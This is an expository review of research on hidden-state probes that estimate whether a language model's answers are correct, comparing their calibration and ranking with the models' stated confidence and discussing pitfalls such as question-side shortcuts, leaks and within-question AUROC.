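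Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that the final layers mostly serve to predict the next token, which may have more to do with grammar than with whether the answer is right. Their results fit this explanation. Probes tended to improve towards the later layers when models answered in a few words, where the next token was often part of the answer, while the best layer was more often in the middle when models answered in full sentences.

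A probe can also combine layers instead of using just one. The probe in *Shared Doubt* (2026) takes a weighted average of all layers, with weights learned when the probe is trained.

### Before, during and after the answer

A hidden state reflects only the text up to its own token, so what a probe can detect depends on the token where it is applied. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe on the hidden state at the last token of a programming task, before the model has written any code. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.881 in predicting whether the code would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based only on prompt length.

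A probe that reads the hidden state before the first word of the answer can't distinguish between different answers to the same question. If a model samples ten answers and seven are right, that hidden state is identical for all ten, so the probe gives them all the same probability, ideally 70%, the model's success rate on the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses this success rate as the quantity to predict. The limit disappears if the software always picks the most probable token, as in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' tests, because each question then has only one answer.

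A probe that reads hidden states later in a response can use whatever the model has worked out by then. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, applied a probe to reasoning models' intermediate answers. They used its scores to decide when to stop generating, which cut the number of tokens by 24% without losing accuracy. Kale compared probes before and after the answer and found that the later ones had lower calibration error in most layers. Kale then trained a pre-answer probe to reproduce the later probe's probabilities instead of the right-or-wrong labels, which recovered much of the improvement.

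Probing a hidden state late in the response may not reveal much about the particular answer. Xi and colleagues tried seven positions, from the end of the reasoning to the token where the model states its confidence, and chose the token just before the answer because it gave the most stable results. The answer is usually already determined by then. Yet when they compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B. The probe mostly separates questions the model can answer from those it can't.

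### Targets other than correctness

The same method works for any label researchers can attach to a hidden state, and the label determines what the probability means. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes separate probes for predicting whether an answer is right and for predicting the confidence the model will state. A probe that perfectly predicted stated confidence would reproduce all of the model's overconfidence.

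Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict whether repeated answers would agree. For each question, they sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ s log s,

where s is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers of "Canberra" give an entropy of 0, eight of "Canberra" and two of "Sydney" give 0.50, and ten different cities give 2.30. The researchers labelled each question as high or low in entropy and fitted a probe to these labels. Its output is the probability that the model's answers vary, so it would need rescaling before anyone could read it as the probability of a mistake.

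Probes can be trained on this target without knowing the right answers. On the kinds of questions used in training, these probes were about as good at detecting wrong answers as probes trained on correctness. On new kinds, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest this may be because disagreement is a property of the model itself, while correctness also depends on the outside world. They also suggest that correctness probes may learn features specific to their training questions. Neither kind of probe was as good as sampling ten answers, and a disagreement probe, like sampling, misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

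A probe can also estimate a whole range of possible outputs. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Meta's Llama 2 7B a series of numbers to continue. Normally, finding out how uncertain the model is about the next number means generating it many times, digit by digit. The researchers instead trained probes to predict the median and other quantiles of the model's answers from the hidden states at the end of the series. (The 90% quantile, for instance, is the value that 90% of the answers fall below.)

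Because the numbers ranged from fractions to many thousands, each probe had one part to predict the order of magnitude and another to predict the value within it. Both parts were small neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns than a weighted sum. To learn a quantile τ, the probe makes a guess q and receives a "pinball" loss for each of 100 numbers y sampled from the model:

loss = max(τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y)).

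For τ = 0.9, guessing one unit too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and guessing one unit too high adds 0.1. The total loss is lowest when nine tenths of the samples fall below the guess, which makes the guess the 90% quantile.

On artificial series, the probes' 90% intervals contained about 91% of the numbers that the model generated, and their 50% intervals contained 48% to 53%. The probes therefore matched the model's own distribution, which could itself be wrong about the series. The researchers tested a related probe, which predicts the model's average answer, against the real next value. It was about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 generated numbers.

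The intervals were less reliable on real data, such as birth and airline passenger counts. The 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's numbers when the probe's training data included other series from the same collections, 82.1% when it included none from those collections, and 67.7% when it included only artificial series.

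## Are probes better calibrated than the model's own words?

Probes are better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities on factual questions, usually by a wide margin. In a comparison covering two reasoning models and four sets of factual questions, the probes' ECE was 5 to 38 times lower. On mathematics, probes ranked answers better but were not reliably better calibrated, and in two tests the stated probabilities had the lower ECE.

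### The first comparisons

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) compared several ways of estimating eight models' confidence on two tasks: judging whether a statement was true and predicting whether the model could answer a question. A trained probe was the most reliable method on both. The paper recommends stated confidence as a fallback for people without labelled data or access to a model's weights. It predicts that the gap will shrink as models get better at following instructions.

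*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) was less favourable to probes. It compared an ordinary probe with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights inside the model. LoRA changes the hidden states to make them more useful for predicting mistakes, and this change was key to good performance. Xi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that probes on unchanged hidden states generalise poorly. If so, a probe that is calibrated on the kind of question used to train it might be poorly calibrated on another kind.

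### Factual questions

Xi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, a smaller reasoning model. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, ten times per question, and ended each response with a confidence from 1 to 100. The researchers trained the probes on one benchmark only, TriviaQA. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Questions | Share right | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | Brier, stated | Brier, probe |
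|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.825 | 0.948 | 0.184 | 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 | 0.455 | 0.097 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.705 | 0.826 | 0.416 | 0.177 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.627 | 0.704 | 0.532 | 0.076 |

Qwen's stated probabilities stayed high as the questions got harder, so they were furthest from its actual accuracy on SimpleQA, where about one answer in 15 was right. The probe's ECE stayed below 0.08 on all four benchmarks, although Qwen's accuracy ranged from 7% to 73%.

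Ministral's results were similar. Its stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.247 on TriviaQA, 0.627 on EntityQuestions and 0.513 on NQ-open, compared with 0.023, 0.043 and 0.106 for its probe. The probe's AUROC was also higher on every benchmark, by 0.10 to 0.25.

Models don't always give a probability when asked. Qwen stated a readable one in 98.0% of its TriviaQA responses but only 72.3% of its NQ-open responses, while the probe produced one for nearly every response. The missing probabilities don't explain the probe's advantage. When the researchers counted each of them as 0%, the ECE of Qwen's stated probabilities on SimpleQA fell from 0.661 to 0.545, still about seven times the probe's.

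The probe's exact ECE is less certain than the size of its lead. In ten random samples of 500 from the 10,000 TriviaQA answers, the probe's ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053, compared with 0.015 on the full set, because small samples bias ECE upward. The choice of probe also affects ECE. The worst of the 40 Qwen probes with near-equal validation scores had an ECE of 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA. Both figures are roughly double those in the table, but still far below the stated probabilities' 0.436 and 0.661.

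Qwen's stated probabilities were informative but poorly calibrated. Xi and colleagues averaged them for each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions into ten equal groups, from least to most confident. In the lowest group, Qwen stated 67.5% on average and was right 14.1% of the time. In the third group it stated 86.6% and was right 42.3% of the time, and in the fifth it stated 93.8% and was right 89.1% of the time. Stated confidence rose with accuracy, but from the third group to the fifth it rose only seven points while accuracy rose 47. The probe's averages for these three groups were 19.1%, 46.1% and 83.6%.

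Recalibration can fix a scale like this. The researchers used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve from stated probability to observed accuracy that never goes down. They fitted it to the same TriviaQA training questions as the probe. On new TriviaQA questions, the ECE of the stated probabilities fell from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's. The probe's advantage in calibration disappeared once the stated probabilities were recalibrated on the same labelled data. The probe still ranked answers better, because a curve that never goes down can't reverse the order of two answers. The recalibrated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.128, compared with 0.081 for the probe.

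The correction did not carry over to the other three benchmarks, where the rescaled probabilities had an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.062 for the probe in the same set of evaluations. A curve fitted where Qwen is right 73% of the time gives probabilities that are too high where it is right 27% of the time. The curve's only input is the stated number, whereas the probe uses the hidden states, which change with the question.

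To test whether the probe merely detects visible signs of difficulty, such as a long or hesitant response, the researchers fitted the same kind of classifier to four features that don't require hidden states: the response's length, its number of hesitations, the stated probability and the token probability. On TriviaQA, it did fairly well, with an ECE of 0.042 and an AUROC of 0.858. On the other benchmarks, its average ECE was 0.332 and its average AUROC was 0.697, lower than the 0.715 of the stated probabilities alone. The hidden states evidently contain information about correctness that these features lack, and that information carries over better to new questions.

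The probe's lead was smaller on multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained new probes on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, leaving out the subjects that need calculation. Qwen got 84% of the questions right. Its stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.085 and an AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.030 and 0.857 for its probe. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options per question, the probe's ECE was 0.089, compared with 0.127 for the stated probabilities. A model that almost always states about 90% can't be badly calibrated on questions it usually gets right, so a probe has less to correct.

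### From facts to logic and mathematics

Kale compared probes with stated probabilities on three kinds of question, using five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Kale trained each probe on roughly 1,000 labelled questions of the same kind as the test questions. The table shows the average change in ECE and AUROC across the five models when probes replace stated probabilities. A negative change in ECE is an improvement.

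| Questions | ECE, before answering | AUROC, before answering | ECE, after answering | AUROC, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | −0.18 | +0.11 | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Logic | −0.20 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| Mathematics | −0.01 | +0.05 | −0.06 | +0.07 |

On factual and logic questions, the probes cut the calibration error by about half or more compared with the models' stated probabilities. The averages use each model's lowest test error across layers, so a layer chosen in advance might do slightly worse, but the gains are too large for this to matter much.

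The average gain on mathematics was small, and results differed between models. Before the model answered, the probe had a higher ECE than the stated probabilities for Qwen3-7B (0.44 against 0.41) and Mistral Nemo (0.33 against 0.27), but a lower ECE for the other three models. After the model answered, the probe had a lower ECE for all five, though by only 0.01 for Qwen3-7B.

The probes seem to be the problem on mathematics, because the models' stated probabilities were about as badly calibrated there as on the other questions. The best probes applied after the answer had ECEs of 0.08 to 0.13 on factual questions but 0.18 to 0.36 on mathematics. Their AUROCs were also lower on mathematics, which suggests that it is harder to tell from these hidden states whether a calculation is right. When the signal is weak, a probe fitted to about 1,000 examples is more likely to learn accidental patterns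 and become overconfident. In a separate test with 600 training questions, more complex probes (small neural networks) were worse calibrated after the answer, with ECEs of 0.33 to 0.48 compared with 0.10 to 0.22 for ordinary probes.

### Predicting the later estimate before the model answers

Probes do better after the model has answered, but waiting for the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute. Kale avoided the extra compute by training a pre-answer predictor on the post-answer probe's probabilities. In a test on all three kinds of question, the predictor's ECE fell between those of the ordinary pre-answer and post-answer probes.

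| Predictor | Factual | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe before the answer | 0.156 | 0.231 | 0.275 |
| Predictor of the later probe's estimate | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.250 |
| Probe after the answer | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |

The predictor closed about two thirds of the gap on factual questions, and half or slightly more on logic and mathematics, probably because a probability is a more informative target than a right-or-wrong label. Two questions that the model answered correctly have the same label even if it nearly got one of them wrong, while the later probe may give them probabilities of 95% and 55%.

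With 25 training examples, the predictor had an average ECE of 0.26, compared with 0.30 for an ordinary probe applied before the answer. With 500 examples, the averages were 0.19 and 0.23. Kale calls the method sample-efficient for this reason, but the later probe that supplied the targets was trained on the full set of labelled questions. The method saves computation when the predictor is in use, but it still needs labels.

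The predictor was less well calibrated on datasets it had not been trained on. When Kale trained it on two datasets and tested it on a third of the same kind, its average ECE with 500 training examples was 0.27, better than the roughly 0.35 for the probabilities the models stated before answering. With 25 examples, its ECE was 0.40, so a probe trained on very little data can be worse calibrated than the model's stated probabilities. When Kale trained the predictor on one kind of question and tested it on another, for example training on facts and testing on mathematics, it had no consistent advantage over an ordinary probe.

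### Mathematics and training for calibration

Xi and colleagues also applied their trivia-trained probe, without any adjustment, to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B was right in 94.4% of the responses they scored. Its stated probabilities were better calibrated than the probe's, with an ECE of 0.045 compared with 0.398. However, the probe was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.864 compared with 0.638 for the stated probabilities.

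The stated probabilities had a low ECE mostly because the test was easy. Qwen tends to state high probabilities whatever the question, and here nearly all its answers were right. Its Brier score was 0.052, hardly better than the 0.053 it would have received by stating 94.4% every time. The probe, however, was miscalibrated by more than the change in accuracy can explain. A probe that gave every answer 73%, the share Qwen got right on TriviaQA, would have had an ECE of about 0.21.

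A probe trained on mathematics should have a better chance. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on about 4,000 mathematics questions and tested them on 145 problems from the AIME and AMC, two American mathematics competitions, with four responses to each. The probes used the hidden state just before the final answer. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B without extra training to a version trained with DCPO, a method that improves the model's answers and its stated confidence as separate goals.

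For the DCPO model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.929. The best method without a probe had 0.865, and it used the token probabilities of the whole response, so stated confidence ranked the answers no better than that. For calibration, the best method without a probe was stated confidence after isotonic regression. Its ECE was 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. (The paper gives the difference as 0.040, which doesn't match these two figures, but the rescaled stated confidence comes out ahead either way.)

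The comparison favours the stated confidence, since the model had learned to state it well and the researchers then rescaled it. Even so, it shows that a probe does not always have the lower calibration error. Similarly, on TriviaQA, rescaling removed the probe's lead in calibration but not in ranking. In the mathematics test, though, the rescaled probabilities stayed well calibrated on competition problems. On MATH-500, whose problems are closer to the probe's training questions, rescaled stated confidence could also have a lower ECE than the probe.

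The version without extra training did not state probabilities in this test. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083, compared with 0.752 and 0.270 for the best results from token probabilities. Probes trained on random labels, or on hidden states shuffled between responses, ranked answers no better than chance, so a flaw in the test is unlikely to explain the real probes' results.

### Medical text

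Doctors and hospitals often act when a probability passes a threshold, so both its value and its ranking matter. Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, compared stated probabilities with token probabilities in six open models. Four of their five datasets contained medical exam or knowledge questions, and the fifth contained notes from the health records of 200 patients. The researchers reduced every question to two options so they could read the token probability of the chosen one.

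Token probabilities generally had a higher AUROC than stated probabilities, and the gap was larger for small models. One reason is that models usually state round numbers such as 80% or 90%, which leaves many answers tied. Models also sometimes chose one of two answers and then gave it a probability below 50%. Gu and colleagues did not test a probe, but their results show that a model's output layer can contain information about its answer that is missing from the stated number. They also found that both kinds of probability were often extreme when the answer was wrong.

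*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) compares stated probabilities with hidden-state probabilities in a system that reads medical reports. The system estimates whether a patient has a particular disorder, such as a narrowing in the spine described in an MRI report. It handles the clear cases itself and passes the uncertain ones to a doctor, with the main reason for and against the diagnosis.

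The language model, which has 13 billion parameters, writes a probability at the end of its explanation. A small neural network gives a second probability from the model's final-layer hidden states, averaged over all the tokens in its output. Unlike most of the probes above, this one estimates whether the disorder is present, not whether the model's answer is right. A third probability is the average of these two. The system then computes how far a probability p is from an even chance:

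confidence = 2 × |p − 0.5|.

The system passes the cases with the lowest confidence to a doctor. If the model states a probability of 60% for a report, the confidence is 0.2, which is twice the distance from 50%. If the hidden-state probability for the same report is 90%, the average is 75% and the confidence rises to 0.5, so a doctor may no longer see the case. Strong and colleagues report that combining the two sources improved the selection of cases. This suggests that the model's words and its hidden states contain partly different information, and that a user with access to both can use both.

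They also point out a weakness of ECE when a disorder is rare. Most reports then get a probability near zero, and the lowest bin dominates the average. Their alternative gives each bin the weight

(1 − γ) × n/N + γ/M,

where n/N is the bin's share of the cases, M is the number of bins, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses. With γ = 0 this is ordinary ECE, and with γ = 1 every bin counts equally. They used ten bins and γ = 0.3.

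Suppose 990 of 1,000 reports fall into the lowest bin, where the probabilities are off by 1 percentage point, and the other 10 fall into a high bin, where they are off by 40 points. Ordinary ECE is 0.014, which looks excellent even though the system is badly wrong about the patients it considers most likely to be ill. The adjusted figure is 0.022. A drawback of the adjustment is that it gives more weight to bins with few cases, where chance affects the observed accuracy most.

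### Where probes win and where they don't

Probes' calibration advantage over stated probabilities is clearest on factual questions, especially when no labelled data exists for that type of question. Probes are also better calibrated on forecasts of real events, and on logic questions if they were trained on similar ones. The advantage can disappear when the stated probabilities are also adjusted using labelled data. For example, Ghosh and colleagues found that rescaled stated probabilities and the probe had almost the same ECE in small Qwen2.5 models. On mathematics, the evidence doesn't show that either method is better calibrated.

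Probes outperform stated probabilities more consistently in ranking than in calibration. They had the higher AUROC on all the factual benchmarks and in the mathematics tests, including those where their calibration was worse. A probe is therefore usually the better choice for a user who only needs to decide which answers to check first. However, most of this advantage comes from ranking answers to different questions, and probes are much weaker at ranking different answers to the same question.

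On SimpleQA, neither the probe nor Qwen's stated probabilities did better than giving every answer 0%. Qwen got so few answers right that this would have had a Brier score of 0.066, compared with 0.076 for the probe and 0.532 for the stated probabilities. Giving every answer 0% would also have had a slightly lower ECE than the probe. The probe correctly gave low probabilities, but it could barely pick out the few right answers. Its resolution in Murphy's split was only 0.004, compared with 0.116 on TriviaQA.

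Consistent mistakes are a harder problem because the model gives no sign of uncertainty. Xi and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question with the options in four different orders. When Qwen's usual choice changed with the order, it was right 42% of the time. On average, it stated 85% confidence for these questions, and the probe gave a more realistic 57%. When Qwen usually chose the same wrong answer in every order, only about 4% of its responses were right, but it stated 89% confidence and the probe gave 67%.

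## How much of the probe's advantage comes from the comparison itself?

A probe can do better than a model's stated probabilities because researchers fitted it to thousands of graded answers, because the wording of a question indicates its difficulty, or because the test score depends on something other than separating right answers from wrong ones. These are alternatives to the common explanation that the model has information about its accuracy that its stated probabilities don't reflect. On factual questions, labelled data of the same kind can close the whole gap in ECE but only part of the gap in AUROC. Part of the remaining AUROC gap comes from information about the question rather than the particular answer.

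### The probe's labels

Xi and colleagues fitted their probe to about 10,000 graded answers, while the model stated its probabilities without any feedback on how often it was right. Access to those grades alone can produce a large difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between the two.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It states 95% for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 85% for the other 50, of which 15 are right. With enough graded answers, anyone can learn to replace 95% with 90% and 85% with 30%. Two probes also score these answers. Probe 1 gives 90% and 30% to the same two groups. Probe 2 groups the answers differently, giving 96% to 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 24% to the other 50, of which 12 are right.

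| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.30 | 0.8125 | 0.3025 |
| Stated probability, recalibrated | 0 | 0.8125 | 0.15 |
| Probe 1 | 0 | 0.8125 | 0.15 |
| Probe 2 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.1104 |

Recalibration reduces the ECE to zero but doesn't change the AUROC, because the same 50 answers still have the higher probability. Probe 1 looks far better than the raw stated probability, but only because it uses the labels. Only Probe 2 provides information that the stated probability doesn't.

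Some real probes resemble Probe 1. On one set of forecasting questions, Sarfati and colleagues' probe had about half the ECE of the stated probabilities, but both had an AUROC of about 0.76. Equal AUROCs don't prove that the two scores rank the answers in the same order, but they give no sign that the probe has extra information.

Xi and colleagues' probes resemble Probe 2. They had a higher AUROC than the stated probabilities on all four factual benchmarks for both models, and recalibration can't produce that advantage. On TriviaQA, recalibration closed the gap in ECE for both Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, but the AUROC of Ministral's stated probabilities stayed at 0.669, compared with 0.919 for the probe.

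Labels can also improve ranking, however, if a classifier has more than one input. On TriviaQA, Xi and colleagues' classifier based on four surface features, such as response length, had an AUROC of 0.770 for Ministral, closing two fifths of the gap between the stated probability and the probe. For Qwen, the same kind of classifier closed about a quarter of the gap. So some of the probe's gain in ranking requires labels but not hidden states.

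### The wording of the question

When a probe ranks answers better than the stated probabilities do, the extra information it uses may be about the question rather than what the model knows. A hidden state encodes both the question and anything the model has retrieved to answer it, and questions differ in ways that predict mistakes. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several of these differences. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a classifier can predict its mistakes well by recognising the subject. Questions with two options are easier to guess than open ones. Some datasets list only one of several right answers, such as "physics" for Daniel Bernoulli's field, so the grader marks the other right answers wrong, whatever the model knows.

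Seo and colleagues estimate the model's own contribution by subtraction:

contribution of the model's state ≈ score using everything − score using the question alone.

By this measure, existing methods for predicting mistakes rely heavily on the question. The subtraction probably understates the model's contribution, because it credits any overlapping information to the question. For example, if a model is unsure about minor football clubs, the words "football club" predict its mistakes, even though its uncertainty may be real.

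Ghosh and colleagues compared probes on Qwen2.5 models with a baseline classifier that uses only the text of the question. The baseline uses TF-IDF, which represents a question by the words it contains and gives more weight to rare words. They fitted probes at 21 depths in the network and looked for the first depth at which a probe reached an AUROC of 0.65 and held it at the next. At that depth, the baseline beat the probe in 12 of the 24 reported combinations of model and question set, and tied with it in one. Nine of those 12 were among the 11 combinations with factual questions.

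This first depth was often only the first or second layer, which makes the comparison hard for the probe. At their best depth, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.88 on factual questions and 0.79 on mathematics, compared with 0.81 and 0.64 for the word-based classifier. On factual questions, the words alone therefore gave about four fifths of the probes' improvement over guessing. Even these gaps overstate the probes' advantage, because the 24 combinations include only those in which the probe beat the baseline at some depth. The probes predicted whether sampled answers would disagree, not whether an answer was right.

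*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes for answer correctness with four baselines, which used the question's words, its length and similar statistics, its subject, and the expected difficulty of its category. On 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, which is within the noise. The questions included obscure facts from before the model's training data ended, since a probe can score well on a mix of famous old facts and recent events just by detecting a recent date. On the obscure facts alone, the probe was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best baseline.

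The result was very different for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, whose probe beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points on balanced samples of two trivia sets. On datasets it wasn't trained on, the probe kept about 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common outcome, while the probes for Qwen and Google's Gemma 2 2B transferred poorly. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since moving to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model changed the margin by less than 2 points. Kazei points instead to Llama 3's training, which included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The description "the model knows" may therefore fit some small models better than others.

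Hidden states can also improve a baseline's predictions even when they do no better than the baseline on their own. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. A baseline using token probabilities and features of the question predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.681, and hidden states alone had 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05, so the two sources overlapped only partly.

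Xi and colleagues used four surface features that describe only the response, and did not fit a classifier to the words of the question. Their probe may therefore have learned only which trivia topics are hard. Their best evidence against this is that the trivia-trained probe stayed calibrated on EntityQuestions, where the model's accuracy was far lower. A probe that had learned only that would be unlikely to stay calibrated there.

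### Hard questions and wrong answers

Even a probe that reflects the model's own knowledge could detect only which questions the model tends to get right. AUROC hardly distinguishes this from detecting which individual answers are right.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. The agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each and solved the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failing and every attempt at the second a 90% chance. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed attempt and a successful one, the predictor orders 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is 0.90. Within each task its AUROC is 0.5,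 because it gives all ten attempts the same score.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions,

where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the two-task example λ is 0.18, but in real tests it is tiny. Xi and colleagues' trivia test for Qwen3-14B has almost 20 million right-wrong pairs. Only 266 questions got both right and wrong answers, and with ten answers each, a question can supply at most 25 pairs. That makes λ at most 0.0004. The probe's overall AUROC of 0.948 would be practically the same if it ranked the answers to each question backwards.

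Xi and colleagues therefore also measured AUROC within questions. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B.

| Questions | Probe | Sampling agreement | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| NQ-open | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| SimpleQA | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| All four | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 |

The within-question scores are all much lower than the overall AUROCs, so most of the probe's apparent skill comes from separating easy questions from hard ones. Within questions, the probe's lead over the stated probability is about 0.10 on TriviaQA and EntityQuestions, nearly as large as it is overall. The lead shrinks to 0.03 on NQ-open and disappears on SimpleQA. The probe therefore captures some information about particular answers that the stated probability doesn't, at least on the easier datasets. Sampling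 agreement captures about as much. When Xi and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of several answers, its picks were about as accurate as the most common answer.

The signal is weaker still near the start of a response. Bulut used 128 mathematics problems, each with 256 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and rebuilt a published probe that predicts success after the first four tokens. Its overall AUROC was 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions to compare, it was 0.496, no better than guessing. Scoring each solution by the model's success rate on its other attempts at the same problem gave an overall AUROC of 0.981. A probe trained on differences within problems reached only 0.556 after 32 tokens and was little better than chance later on.

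Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a similar result in agents. Two models each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times, and the researchers probed their hidden states after one to ten turns. The probes' average AUROC within tasks was near chance, at 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, a baseline that used only the length of the attempt so far had a higher overall AUROC than the best probe at every checkpoint, but it was also at chance within tasks. In a separate set of agents, predictors based on the visible record of an attempt improved from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after 20, so information about a particular attempt builds up later.

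When a probe does separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, it may be detecting something other than correctness. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe correctly ranked 76% of right-wrong pairs when the wrong response settled on its answer first, but only 52% of the other pairs. The probe may have been detecting how soon the model would commit to an answer, which happened to be related to whether the answer was right.

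A probe that detects only how difficult a question is can still be useful, because that is enough to calibrate probabilities across questions and to decide which ones a person should check. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' simulations, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success solved 162 tasks on a budget of 2 million tokens, while taking them in turn solved 53. But stopping attempts that look likely to fail requires information about the particular attempt, and it became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, far above what any early predictor achieved.

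### The best ECE and the least information

Ghosh and colleagues compared three scores on 842 questions, and stated probabilities had the lowest ECE but the worst resolution. The low ECE is weak evidence about the models' own statements, because the researchers had already recalibrated the scores, separately for each combination of a model and a set of questions, using a method they did not name. If a score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, recalibration moves nearly all its values to the average success rate of that combination. In nine of the ten combinations, no recalibrated stated probability was above 50%. Recalibration also raised the rank correlation between stated probabilities and the probe's scores from 0.086 to 0.83, mostly because both now reflected how hard each combination was.

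This affects resolution as well. Suppose a model gets 10% of one set of questions right and 46% of another set of the same size. Giving every question the average accuracy for its set produces an ECE of 0 and a resolution of 0.032, the same resolution as the stated probabilities had in this test. So that modest resolution might reflect little more than differences between the ten combinations.

The test is also a poor guide to probes in general. A probe that predicts disagreement will probably do somewhat worse than sampling agreement itself, while one trained on correctness might have done better than both. However, the study compared all three scores on the same questions, which matters because the full data had stated probabilities for only 1,166 test questions but sampling agreement for 2,451.

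Sarfati and colleagues prefer the Brier score as a single summary of their probes because a probe with almost no ability to rank answers can easily have a low ECE.

### Leaks and shifted scales

A probe may also see text that reveals what it is supposed to predict. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on two open models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, using the prompt and the reasoning up to the final answer. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer in the reasoning. On all 2,960 test responses, the probe's AUROC was 0.099 higher than that of the stated probabilities. On the 423 responses that had a usable stated probability and no drafted answer, the difference was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so it could be zero.

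If the model has already drafted an answer when the probe reads its hidden states, the probe doesn't necessarily have an unfair advantage over a stated probability, since the model has usually settled on its answer by the time it states a probability. But the draft does undermine a claim that the hidden states reveal the outcome before the model commits to an answer. A drafted probability is a more direct problem because the probe could copy it, and GLM-4.5-Air sometimes wrote one in the middle of its reasoning. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those responses, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.110, compared with 0.092 on the full set, so copying doesn't explain its advantage.

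Leaks can be hard to notice. An early version of Ghosh and colleagues' software recorded hidden states from the model's output when it should have recorded only those from the prompt. They fixed the error and added a test for it. With agents, a common leak comes from measuring progress as a share of the whole attempt, which requires knowing the final length before the agent has finished. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor and found an AUROC of 0.630 a quarter of the way through each attempt, but 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of work. Predicting failure from the attempt's final length alone gave 0.614.

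Even without a leak, probabilities fitted to one kind of data may be poorly calibrated on another, as with Xi and colleagues' trivia-trained probe on MATH-500. Recalibrated stated probabilities transferred poorly even between sets of factual questions. For Ministral, their ECE rose from 0.020 on TriviaQA to an average of 0.316 on the other three sets. A simpler correction with two adjustable parameters did no better, averaging 0.341 for Ministral and 0.294 for Qwen. Which method looks better calibrated can therefore depend on the choice of test questions.

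### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison applies both methods to the same responses and uses the same graded answers to fit the probe and to recalibrate the stated probability. Researchers should choose the layer and other settings without looking at the test questions, some of which should be of a kind for which neither method had labels. They should report AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE, and make sure the probe's input contains no drafted probability or other information from later in the response.

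Studies of probes need a baseline that uses only the question and is fitted to the same labels. If they claim that a probe can tell a right answer from a wrong one, they also need several answers to each question. Bulut argues that a high overall AUROC should be treated as a measure of question difficulty until one of these two checks shows otherwise.

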